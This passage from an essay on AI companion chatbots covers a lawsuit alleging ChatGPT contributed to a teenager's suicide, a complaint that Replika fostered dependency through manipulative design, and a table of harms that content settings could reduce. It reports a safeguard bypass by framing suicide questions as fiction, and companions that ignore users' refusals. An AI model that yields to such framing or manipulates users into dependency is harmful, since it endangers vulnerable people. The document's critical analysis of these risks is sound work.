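In the second lawsuit, from August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility. The case doesn't fit well under role-play with AI characters, because he had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. He reportedly got past some of its safeguards by saying that his questions were for a story. If so, a setting that allows suicide as a theme in fiction needs firm limits. The assistant can write about a character's despair, but it shouldn't supply methods to anyone, and it still has to respond when the questions seem to be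 about the user.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* also mentions a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission alleging that Replika drew users into dependency through misleading claims and manipulative design. The studies of Character.AI and Replika described here didn't measure whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which some Replika users reported fewer suicidal thoughts, an encouraging result that relies on self-reports.

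### Which harms settings could reduce

| Harm | What a content setting could do | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual advances that the user didn't want | Prevent most of them, if the model obeys | A stop button that works without the model; no sales offers tied to advances |
| Scenes that an adult wanted and a filter cut off | Allow them | A reliable age check |
| Grief after a company changes a companion | Little, since the company can remove the setting too | Notice, and time with the old version |
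| Use that crowds out sleep, school or friends | Almost nothing | Breaks, time limits and help with cutting down |
| Suicidal thoughts that a user reveals in a role-play | Nothing, and excluding the theme could hide them | Leaving the story and offering a way to reach a person |

Blake and colleagues propose several measures of the kind in the last two rows, including mood check-ins, pauses during long sessions, and having a character step out of the story when a young person seems to want real advice. They haven't tested these ideas. They also report that Character.AI users had mixed reactions to generic helpline numbers, so a provider should ask young people what kind of help they would accept.

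Better settings could even strengthen dependence. A companion that ignores "no" gives people a reason to leave, as many of Replika's reviewers evidently wanted to, but one that respects every preference is more pleasant to talk to all day. A Character.AI user in Kieserman and colleagues' study expected never to find a partner as perfect as the chatbot had been. Chatbots should still respect what users want, but a provider that improves its settings should also check whether people are spending more time with its characters than they would like.
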